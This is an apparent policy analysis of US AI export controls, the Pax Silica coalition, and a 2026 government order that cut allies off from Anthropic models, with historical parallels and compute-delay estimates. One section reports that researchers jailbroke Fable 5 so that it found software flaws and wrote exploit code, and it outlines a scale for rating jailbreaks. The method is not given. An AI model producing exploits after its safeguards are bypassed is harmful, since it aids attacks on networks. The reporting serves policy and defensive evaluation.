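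### Pax Silica from launch to the San Francisco Declaration

The Trump administration's main attempt to organise a wider coalition is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched on 12 December 2025. The United States signed the founding declaration with Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates became the eighth and ninth signatories, according to the Hudson Institute. India joined in February, on the last day of its AI summit (Bhandari, 2026, *India Signs the Pax Silica*).

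Ten more countries signed the Pax Silica declaration around the initiative's second summit in June, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The European Union joined on 25 June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* puts the number of signatories at 25 by October.

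The *Pax Silica Declaration* covers the whole supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and frontier models. Members say they will "endeavor to provide" trusted partners with access to AI technology. They also recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce their own policies on sensitive technologies. The declaration does not oblige any member to refuse a sale, adopt a particular control or share a particular product.

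Ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), drawing on the State Department's announcement, reports that the signatories want to protect sensitive technology, including know-how and manufacturing capability, and critical infrastructure such as ports and power networks. The governments also proposed five working groups, on subjects from innovation policy to supply chain security.

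This declaration isn't binding either. It creates no trade bans or treaty-like obligations, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). CoCom had no treaty behind it, so the declaration doesn't necessarily need one to work. It differs from CoCom more in what its members agreed to do.

| | CoCom | Wassenaar | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common list of controlled goods | Yes | Yes | Broad categories only |
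| One member can block another's sale | Yes, for the more sensitive goods | No | No |
| Target | Soviet bloc and China | No state | China, though not by name |
| Main benefit for members | Security, and early American aid | Common standards and information | Investment and access to American AI |

### The letter about choosing sides

China has started a coalition of its own. In July 2026, 29 governments founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. Kazakhstan joined three weeks after signing the Pax Silica declaration, and in October was still the only country in both.

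Martina (2026), in *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, reported for Reuters in August that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of a separate American statement on AI. In the draft, the department warned that countries could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft did not name China, but an American official told Reuters that partners "can't have it both ways". Reuters could not establish when the department would send the letter or whether it would revise it first.

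Such a demand might work on Kazakhstan, for example, because it relies on American chips. Its two national supercomputers use Nvidia H200 chips, and the first was late because the country had to wait for an American export licence. It also plans a data centre complex with 100,000 AI chips, including newer Nvidia models. But the demand might fail, because China supplies other parts of Kazakhstan's AI infrastructure and Kazakhstan has minerals that the United States wants. The political analyst Ian Bremmer, in GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world’s AI alliances?* (2026), calls Pax Silica overdue but doubts that Washington should force a choice, because many governments already worry about depending on American policies that may not last.

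### Does Pax Silica have enough substance?

Christopher Cytera, writing for the think tank CEPA before the EU joined the coalition, found its membership criteria unclear and its commitments vague. He quotes Pablo Chavez of CNAS, who objects that Washington lets Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, and takes a 25% fee, while asking partners to coordinate their controls: "Discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington." Allies could have made a similar complaint about American exceptions in the 1970s. An ally will find it hard to tell its own companies to give up sales while the United States collects a fee on similar sales.

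Supporters see Pax Silica as a way to attract members before asking much of them. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean considers it the best available coalition for the purpose because the United States can ask each partner to contribute what it does best. But Bean finds few tangible results so far and warns that the effort will suffer if partners see no clear benefits.

Those benefits remain limited. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* reports that members will get "concierge" help with buying American AI products, but that foreign companies appear unable to join the groups that sell them under the related American export programme. In March the State Department announced plans to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of that money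 Congress had approved or the department had spent.

Membership can also be unpopular at home. In the Philippines, tens of thousands of people protested against a planned Pax Silica industrial hub that they fear will strain water and electricity supplies (Maxwell, 2026, *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*). In China, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (Science and Technology Daily, 2026) calls the signatories an "exclusive small circle".

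Earlier in 2026 the Netherlands attended Pax Silica meetings without signing. In mid-November Maxwell reported, citing Bloomberg, that the Netherlands was likely to sign the San Francisco Declaration within days. The same week, the Dutch government rejected the Match Act. The two positions are easy to reconcile, because the act could cost ASML billions of dollars in sales and the declaration would cost it nothing.

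## What happens when restrictions reach allies

On 12 June 2026, the United States cut off the allies it was recruiting to help keep technology from China from two of the world's most capable AI models. Access returned in less than three weeks. The damage to trust could last longer, because an ally that expects to lose access to a technology has a reason to pay for a substitute, even if it is worse and more expensive.

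### When a substitute is worth the money

Suppose an ally buys access to a technology from abroad, and a sudden cut-off would cost it 60. It could remove the risk by building its own version, which would cost 3 a year more than importing. Or it could keep importing and pay 0.5 a year for a weaker fallback that would reduce the loss to 20. The table shows the expected yearly cost of each choice, on top of the price of importing.

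| Chance of a cut-off each year | Import only | Import with a fallback | Build its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6 | 0.7 | 3 |
| 5% | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 10% | 6 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 15% | 9 | 3.5 | 3 |

If the risk is below 1.25%, the ally should import. Between 1.25% and 12.5%, the fallback is the best choice. Above 12.5%, the ally should build its own version, although in most years the extra spending will bring no benefit.

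The ally has to estimate the risk of being cut off, and the leader can't lower that estimate much by promising access. Such a promise is easy to make when there is no crisis. The ally knows that in a crisis, the leader's officials will weigh an immediate danger against later damage to their country's reputation, so it will believe the promise only if breaking it would clearly hurt the leader. An actual cut-off is much better evidence of the risk. An ally that put the risk at 1% before a shutdown might reasonably put it at 5% or 10% afterwards, even if it thinks the shutdown was an honest mistake.

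The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained in 2019 why a few states hold so much of this power. Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because new users gain most by joining the hub that everyone else uses. A government with legal authority over a hub can shut others out, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, or monitor what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect. Governments have used SWIFT, the messaging network for international bank payments, in both ways. The US Treasury obtained its records after the September 2001 attacks to trace terrorist money, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks to comply with European sanctions that Washington had pressed for.

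Woodward and Rogoyski apply this theory to AI, where the hubs are a few companies and the cloud services that run their models. They expect coercion to drive users away, and to do so faster if it is repeated. Leaving should also be easier in AI than in banking, because a company that changes AI models only loses some quality and has to rewrite some software, while a bank that leaves the main payment network can't easily reach other banks.

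### Britain's bomb, 1943 to 1958

Britain and the United States pooled their atomic research during the Second World War. At Quebec in August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that neither country would use the bomb against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. In September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, they agreed that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat unless both countries decided to end it.

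The 1944 agreement was a poor guarantee because the two leaders had kept it secret and Congress had never voted on it. Roosevelt died in April 1945, and American officials later couldn't find their copy. In August 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which banned sharing most information about atomic weapons with any foreign country, including Britain.

British ministers secretly decided in January 1947 to build an atomic bomb. Britain tested it on 3 October 1952 and had a working hydrogen bomb by November 1957. The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik a month earlier, and President Eisenhower wanted to combine allied science again. Congress changed the law, and the United States and Britain signed a new sharing agreement on 3 July 1958.

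Denying Britain nuclear information gained the United States very little. The Soviet Union still ended the American monopoly by testing a bomb in August 1949, three years before Britain did. The restrictions probably limited what Klaus Fuchs, who returned to Britain in 1946, could learn about later American weapons. But they did not stop Britain from building a bomb, since its scientists had worked at Los Alamos and remembered a great deal.

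The duplication cost Britain nearly £100 million by 1951, most of which the government hid from Parliament, and it occupied scarce scientists and engineers while the country still rationed food. Much of the design work turned out to be unnecessary, since Britain adopted American warhead designs after 1958. But Britain's own program also made it eligible to receive those designs. The 1958 law allowed the United States to share weapon designs only with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own, and Britain was the only one that qualified.

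### Galileo

The American military built the Global Positioning System (GPS) and lets anyone use it for free. Until May 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, so a receiver could be off by about 100 metres. After that it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski write that this possibility alone was enough to make others build alternatives. Russia revived GLONASS, China built BeiDou and Europe built Galileo, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars.

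The United States tried to talk European governments out of building Galileo, their own satellite navigation system. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, wrote to NATO defence ministers about its military risks, but European governments approved its development three months later. A 2004 agreement settled the dispute over radio frequencies, and in 2007 the United States promised that its next generation of GPS satellites would not be able to degrade the civilian signal. By then Europe had committed to Galileo, which began its first services in December 2016, after Europe had spent about €10 billion, roughly three times the early estimates.

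The United States never cut Europe off from GPS, so it gained nothing from denial in this case. Even the errors it deliberately added to the civilian signal had little military value by the end, because users could correct them with signals from ground stations.

The European spending was less wasteful than it looks. Phones now combine Galileo and GPS signals, which makes their positioning more accurate, and when Galileo failed for about six days in July 2019, users carried on with GPS. Europe also had industrial reasons to build satellites, so fear of being cut off from GPS explains only part of the €10 billion.

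An ally that loses access doesn't always build a substitute. After Britain voted to leave the European Union, the EU said it would exclude Britain from the secure government signal of Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system. Britain set aside £92 million in 2018 to design its own system, which it expected to cost £3 billion to £5 billion, and dropped the plan in 2020. It still had GPS, including the American military signal, so a replacement for Galileo wasn't worth billions of pounds.

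### Three tiers of countries

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have formally limited many friendly countries' access to American AI. It exempted a top tier of 18 partners and placed arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia in a bottom tier. Everyone else was in a middle tier, where small orders needed no licence but large ones counted towards a cap.

*The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) describes the rule's limits. A company in a middle-tier country could buy the equivalent of about 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips a year without a licence. Each middle-tier country could receive the equivalent of 50,000 H100s from 2025 to 2027, or 100,000 if its government signed an agreement with Washington. Approved cloud companies could exceed that cap, but could put no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any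 one middle-tier country and 25% in the whole tier. The rule also controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

Few data centres had anywhere near 50,000 chips, so most customers would have noticed little. Governments paid more attention to which countries were in the top tier. It left out Israel, India, Switzerland and two NATO members, Poland and Portugal, and included only 10 of the EU's 27 members. India and Israel complained. The rule also did not make clear what a middle-tier country would have to do to reach the top tier.

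The rule was meant to cover the whole world so that officials would not have to chase smugglers from one region to the next. Washington had tightened controls on the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, partly to stop chips from reaching China, and smuggling had since appeared in Southeast Asia. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, and did not replace it with a general framework. When an emergency came a year later, officials had no agreed way to treat allies differently from other countries.

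### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against hacking and other dangerous uses, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived three days later and barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter did not explain the national security concern in detail. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Customers who reached the models through other companies' cloud services also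 lost access.

The trigger was a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. Amazon's researchers had jailbroken Fable 5, meaning they had got around its safeguards. The model then found several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code that showed how to exploit the flaw.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's case as described by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who said that the bypass enabled "the operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the bypass narrow and said the flaws it revealed were minor. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could produce the same exploit, including its own much smaller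 Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

If those tests are right, the shutdown took away little that attackers couldn't get elsewhere. But the government may have had another reason. Tech Policy Press mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it by distillation. Anthropic's tests of the Amazon bypass have no bearing on that fear. Because the government has not published the letter, allies can't easily judge whether the danger justified the disruption.

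On 26 June a second letter let Anthropic's foreign employees and "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. The partners were American organisations that defend networks or run infrastructure. The letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5 (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. But Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over its foreign Glasswing partners' access to Mythos 5, so the allied defenders with the most use for the stronger model waited longest.

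Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though the filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models and more staff and computing power for joint testing. At the administration's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved.

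### What allied governments did

The leaders of the G7 met in France three days after the shutdown. Newsday (2026) reports that President Macron thought it a "good thing" that Washington recognised the dangers of frontier models, but called its response "strictly nationalist". He warned that American AI companies would lose value if customers feared a sudden cut-off, and said France would spend more on its own AI industry in case cooperation broke down. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, a guest at the summit, raised similar concerns, according to *World leaders want American AI*.

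The European Commission did not object to controls on dangerous models, but its spokesman argued that they should not discriminate against trusted partners and called the episode proof that Europe needed more technology of its own (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI takes centre stage at G7*). Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, was more conciliatory and said that Europe and the United States had to be strong partners in AI (B.T., 2026, *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens*).

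The leaders discussed a scheme to give trusted allied countries or companies access to the best American models. Austria went further and asked the EU to consider offering Anthropic a home in Europe (Stanciuc, 2026, *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe*). European servers alone would not have helped in June, because the order applied to the company wherever its computers were.

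The EU still joined Pax Silica that month, while Fable 5 was offline. Reiners (2026) reports in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* that France dropped its objections after receiving informal assurances that members would not have to copy American chip controls, for example on ASML's machines. The EU's senior digital official, Roberto Viola, also wanted a guarantee of access to American chips and models but did not get one. By October the trusted-partner scheme had not produced one either, and Reiners writes that American controls on frontier models had tightened.

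### Did customers move to other models?

Competitors saw an opportunity at once. The Chinese lab Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown and advertised it as a model that anyone in any country could download. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra as having frontier capability "without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, treat all three announcements as responses to the shutdown. The advertising probably was, but training a large model takes longer than a few days, so the models must already have been close to ready.

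Large European companies were already hedging. At a Paris technology conference the following week, Siemens, Renault, Orange and others said they used a mix of American, Chinese and European models, according to 蕃新聞's *美國AI管制催化歐洲企業轉向多角化佈局 防範供應鏈風險* (2026), a Taiwanese digest of foreign reporting. Orange compared running a Chinese model on its own computers to buying a painting in China and taking it home. The head of the French cloud company OVHcloud admitted that Europe was weak in open models and that Chinese ones now dominated. Chinese models are therefore the practical fallback for many European companies if they can't use American ones.

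The figures that critics cite as evidence of a wider shift don't show one. Graylin and Rosenwasser point to OpenRouter, a service that sends developers' requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the leading models in 2026. But Aigazine had already reported the 61% figure in April, two months before the shutdown. Tunguz found that open-weight models from all countries had 69.1% of the traffic he could classify by 2 June, also before the shutdown. TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026) notes that OpenRouter handles only 1% to 2% of the world's AI text and attracts people who like open models.

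The shutdown's effect on public programmes is just as hard to judge. The EU and Britain were both planning large AI data centres well before June 2026, and a group of companies in Britain was also building a national open-weight model. Xinhua reported in November that the EU's plans had since grown from four or five of these "gigafactories" to seven, at a cost of about €30 billion. The shutdown may have contributed, but the EU had several other reasons, including competition with China. According to an April index by CNAS, about 70% of national AI projects had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American. Many governments are therefore reducing their dependence on American AI services by buying American hardware.

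So by December 2026 the shutdown had clearly changed what allied governments and companies said, with no measurable change in what they used. This fits the earlier example, in which a moderate rise in perceived risk leads an ally to add a cheap fallback and keep importing. American labs' sales in allied countries before and after June would be better evidence than OpenRouter's traffic, especially sales to governments and utilities, which have the most to lose from an interruption.

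### The case for acting first

A government may have good reason to restrict a model before consulting anyone. Ordinary rules can take months to write, but Rozenshtein explains that a letter of the kind Anthropic received takes effect immediately and needs no public consultation. If a bypass really had given every Fable 5 user the hacking ability of Mythos 5, attackers could have used that ability during a few weeks of talks with allies.

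Exempting allies could also have left a gap in the restrictions. A spy or criminal can open an account in Paris as easily as anywhere else, and the Chinese group that misused Anthropic's coding agent in 2025 used ordinary commercial accounts. Allied companies, such as Toshiba's subsidiary, have sold restricted goods before. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official behind Pax Silica, says the June restrictions were meant to keep infrastructure safe, according to The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026).

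Some European observers agree that Washington wasn't trying to coerce its allies. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, accepts that the order may have been misguided or disproportionate, but rejects the idea that it was a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. Reiners considers the order a hasty reaction that used the only legal tool available, and points out that a government that wanted to coerce its allies could do so with less damage to its own companies.

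Nationality was still a strange test for this danger. The letter did not cover American criminals, who could use a jailbreak just as well as foreign ones. It did cut off British hospitals that had no interest in hacking and might have used the model to protect themselves. CEPA argues that the shutdown hurt the people who defend networks. Officials used nationality because export law is about foreigners. A domestic safety law could have suspended the model for everyone until Anthropic fixed the problem. Allies would have lost access for the same 19 days, but they would have had much less reason to think Washington had singled them out.

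American export law may also not cover foreigners' use of online models. These users never receive a model's weights, and export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use software remotely. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if existing law clearly covered it.

### Making a promise that allies can believe

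Reiners thinks the United States should guarantee Europeans access to its AI. Woodward and Rogoyski would supplement the consultation, exemptions and published criteria mentioned earlier with remedies for users when access fails. The Hyde Park agreement suggests that such terms should be public and, if possible, written into law, because a private understanding between two leaders may not outlast either of them. Even a law would need an emergency exception, and allies would worry about how often a president might use it.

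A guarantee would also work only if companies verified allied customers in advance. Anthropic couldn't have exempted allies on 12 June, even if the letter had allowed it, because it couldn't tell which of its users were allies. Verification is feasible for a few thousand hospitals, power companies and government agencies, but much harder for millions of individual users.

Published criteria would help allies to predict when Washington might act. Anthropic has begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google that rates a jailbreak on four points:

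- how much it adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would score low on at least the first two. Companies benefit from low scores, so a government would need its own testers. Allied testers could take part, as Britain's AI Security Institute did when it tested Fable 5's safeguards before the release. An ally that has seen the evidence is less likely to suspect a political motive.

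Restricting allies can also weaken the restrictions on a rival. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warned in 2025 that if the United States restricted its close allies, Japan and the Netherlands might refuse to tighten their controls on chipmaking equipment, or even loosen them, which would help Chinese chipmakers catch up. Dutch companies' loss of an AI model for three weeks is unlikely to make their government let ASML sell its best machines to China, but the government could easily take longer to agree to the next American request.

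American companies' foreign sales also give allies some protection, since cutting allies off costs those companies money. But this protection is limited. In June, the government overrode Anthropic's commercial interests within three days of a major release.

The remaining remedies assume that promises will sometimes fail. Woodward and Rogoyski say that, besides keeping local copies of models, important organisations should use at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, and test the fallback regularly. Organisations also need the hardware to run a downloaded model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, which a small agency is unlikely to have spare. Access to Chinese models is also uncertain, because Beijing could stop their publication, and in July Washington was reportedly considering restrictions on their use.

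Allies can reduce the cost by pooling their efforts. If pooling halved the extra cost of an independent model in the earlier example, from 3 to 1.5 a year, building would become the best choice once the risk passed 5% instead of 12.5%. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, told the G7 lunch that democracies should aim to produce the second most capable AI as well as the most capable. For now, allies are mostly pooling knowledge. On 13 October Britain and Canada renewed a partnership to share information about frontier AI risks and explore joint testing and staff exchanges, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). This will help them judge American and Chinese models, but they will still need someone else's permission or published weights to use the best ones.

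## How the best choice changes as a technology matures

A restriction that protects a lead one year may protect almost nothing five years later, because the rival has caught up, other suppliers have appeared, or the weapon that officials feared no longer needs the restricted item. A Pentagon panel drew up rules for this problem in 1976. In the 1990s, American officials learned from their controls on computers how hard it is to tell when a control has stopped working.

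### Breakthroughs and small improvements

The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976) examines which American technology to keep from the Soviet bloc and China. Most people call it the Bucy report, after J. Fred Bucy, the Texas Instruments executive who chaired the panel. The panel studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors, and reached much the same conclusions for all four.

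Evolutionary advances are the small, successive improvements engineers make in the course of normal work. A revolutionary advance rests on a different idea and lifts a country to a level it might not have reached through years of small improvements. The panel recommended refusing any technology that would be revolutionary for the country receiving it. The government could consider releasing technology that would be only evolutionary for that country, so the same machine could be safe to sell to one country but not to another.

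The panel based this rule on lead time, which it judged by what the recipient's factories could already do and how fast they were improving. If a rival is four steps behind and advances one step a year, selling it technology one step beyond its own saves it a year. Selling it the leader's latest technology saves it four years, which amounts to a breakthrough for that rival.

A lead made of small improvements shrinks whatever the leader does, because the leader has to find each next step alone while the rival adds its own work to what it picks up from others. Controls can only slow this down, and the panel treated their timing as a compromise. Releasing the technology too early lets the rival jump forward, but releasing it once the rival has nearly caught up does little harm.

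Breakthroughs are easier to keep from rivals. Few people understand a new method at first, and those few know that it is valuable. A rival may also have to master an unfamiliar field before it can copy the method. The panel also thought that breakthroughs came mostly in a technology's early years. On this reasoning, withholding a technology is most useful when it is young and changing fast.

The panel most wanted to guard know-how, meaning the detail of how to design and manufacture things. It ranked 17 ways of transferring technology, with building a complete factory for the buyer at the top and trade exhibits at the bottom. Selling a product without detailed maintenance data ranked low, because engineers who took it apart seldom learned how to make it. Officials should judge a product by what it lets the buyer do and ignore the buyer's promises about its use. The panel made an exception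 for "keystone" equipment, the one machine that completes a production line of otherwise ordinary machines. ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines fit that description well.

The panel proposed sharing the key elements of a breakthrough only with members of CoCom. Any member that let them reach a communist country would receive no more strategic know-how. Neutral countries would receive only what the United States was willing to give the Soviet Union directly. In his covering memo, Bucy went further and advised against letting the most critical know-how leave the United States at all.

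Many of the panel's members worked for companies that wanted to sell products with fewer licences, so they had an interest in concluding that products teach a buyer very little. That conclusion also fits computers badly, because what a finished computer lets the buyer do may be exactly what the seller fears. The panel partly recognised this, and warned that large computers gave Soviet programmers experience they could later use for military work.

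### Chasing the computer

In the 1990s the US government rated computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, and required a licence to export any machine above a threshold. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, trace how often the government had to raise that threshold.

| Announced | Threshold (MTOPS) | Buyers affected |
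|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Foreign buyers in general |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Foreign buyers in general |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Civilian buyers in those countries |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Civilian buyers in those countries |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers in those countries |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | All buyers in those countries |
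| January 2002 | 190,000 | All buyers in those countries |

Until August 2000, military buyers in these countries faced lower limits. The threshold rose almost a thousandfold in ten years. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many would have needed a licence for export to China under the 1996 rule.

The 1996 increase followed a study that the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned from Stanford University. In that study, *Building on the Basics*, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) argued that controls on computers made sense only if some important military problems required powerful computers, countries of concern were capable of working on those problems, and governments were able to control the computers.

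From these conditions they worked out a range for the threshold. The lower end was the performance of the most powerful computer that governments could no longer control, or that countries of concern already had. The upper end was the performance needed for the least demanding important military use above that level. Governments could enforce a threshold inside this range, and it would still deny those countries the computing power for at least one important military use.

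Goodman and colleagues considered a computer hard to control if it was small, sold in large numbers through many dealers, and upgradeable by its owner without help. In mid-1995 they put the lower end of the controllable range at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of military research uses started at about 7,000, and a group of battlefield uses, such as defence against anti-ship missiles, at about 10,000.

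Goodman and colleagues expected uncontrollable machines to reach 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997, so the threshold of 7,000 that the government chose in January 1996 would be out of date within two years. Better software was also reducing the computing power that established uses needed. New uses could require more power than uncontrollable machines had, but the researchers suspected that most military uses would be possible on such machines before the end of the decade. They recommended reviewing the threshold at least once a year.

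### What the auditors found

GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, thought the government had relaxed the rules without knowing what it was giving up. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found no real evidence for the Stanford study's claim that exports of such computers could not be controlled. The researchers had called the cost of controlling them too high but had not estimated it. GAO's own enquiries suggested that China and Russia could not easily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from unrestricted suppliers, because Japan, Germany and Britain had controls similar to the American ones. After the change, the number of export licences for computers fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997.

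Nobody had properly examined what the buyers might do with the machines, either. The Stanford researchers lacked the data, and the government did no threat analysis before it raised the threshold. Two and a half years later, the Energy Department finished a study of nuclear uses and concluded that powerful computers could help China's weapons programme most, especially if a ban on nuclear tests forced China to rely on simulation. The control could therefore slow an experienced nuclear power but not a country building its first simple bomb, which would need only a personal computer.

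Two years later GAO reported that the controls no longer worked. Engineers had learned to link many ordinary computers into a cluster to work on one problem. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found clusters, built from parts that anyone could buy, with up to 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the threshold of 28,000 then applied to China. An Indian computing centre on the US Entity List was advertising its own cluster design. Officials at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory said, however, that a cluster was harder to run than to build, because without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs by hand.

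The government still justified each new threshold by what computer companies were about to sell. The law required it to consider every military use up to the new level, but its August 2000 justification covered only 22 of the 172 that GAO counted. *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998), a follow-up to the Stanford study, had already found the controls "much weaker than in the past". It was becoming hard to name an extremely important use that a country of concern was capable of, but only with a computer that governments could still control.

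Ending a control was also slow. In January 2001 President Clinton said he favoured abolishing the computer controls, but a 1997 law required him to keep them. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a better measure and set another threshold. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that 28 of the 29 computers licensed under strict conditions since 2002 would no longer need a licence.

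The Defense Department answered that computers went out of date in three to six years and that nobody could list every military use in such a fast-moving field. GAO replied that a computer too old for an American agency might still be useful to another country's armed forces. GAO is right about tasks with fixed requirements, such as simulating a particular warhead. The Defense Department's argument is stronger for contests such as codebreaking, in which old equipment loses value as the other side improves.

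The Stanford conditions and GAO's complaints reduce to whether governments can still control the item and whether the dangerous use still requires it. If either answer is no, the control costs the exporting country sales and gains it little. American officials repeatedly asked what they could control but said much less about what the rival needed, perhaps because information about prices is easier to get than a foreign weapons programme's plans.

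### Encryption in the 1990s

Controls on encryption failed on both counts. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition and generally let companies export only versions with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke one in eight days using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines.

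The mathematics of strong encryption was public, so programmers anywhere could write their own encryption software, and the American program PGP had been spreading over the internet since 1991. Hostile governments and careful criminals did not need the restricted products. Weak protection mostly affected ordinary customers, most of whom never changed their software's default settings. This probably helped American eavesdroppers for several years.

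The United States lifted most of these restrictions in January 2000. Fifteen years later, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak "export-grade" keys and that attackers could trick browsers into using them, which put users at risk, including Americans.

### How long a shortage of compute delays a rival

A model's maturity depends on more than the speed of chips, because better training methods keep reducing the compute that a given capability needs.

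In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) gave a central estimate that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls about sixfold a year. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They then used three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one set of methods, to estimate how much capability rises with compute alone, and attributed the remaining improvement in leading models to better methods.

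Suppose the leader uses 100 units of compute to train a model and the rival has 10. After one year the same capability takes about 17 units, and after 1.3 years it takes 10. In general, the delay in years is

log(leader's compute / rival's compute) / log(yearly fall in compute needed)

Earlier studies cited in *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, found that the compute needed for the same result halved more slowly, every 9 to 16 months. The table gives the delay for a range of rates.

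| Compute needed for a fixed capability | Delay with a tenth of the leader's compute | Delay with a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| Falls sixfold a year | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| Falls threefold a year | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| Halves every 9 months | 2.5 years | 5.0 years |
| Halves every 16 months | 4.4 years | 8.9 years |

The true rate is very uncertain. Across the three Llama families, Ho and colleagues estimated rates from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. At fiftyfold, a rival with a tenth of the compute would be only seven months behind. Ho and colleagues also had to assume that methods improve at the same rate for small and large training runs. If the gains are larger for the biggest runs, a rival with few chips would benefit less and lag further behind.

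Tightening a control further gains relatively little time. At the sixfold rate, halving the rival's compute delays it by less than five months. Smuggled chips make up about a third of China's AI compute, by the estimate cited earlier, and losing all of them would set China back by less than three months. These figures cover only the delay in training one model, but a shortage also limits how many experiments a rival can run and how many customers it can serve.

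The table also assumes that the rival obtains every new method as soon as the leader does. If the rival gets new methods a year late, it falls roughly another year behind. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, note that leading companies have become much more secretive. OpenAI described GPT-2's design in detail in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. Rivals then learn new methods from leaks, from employees who change companies, or by finding the same idea themselves.

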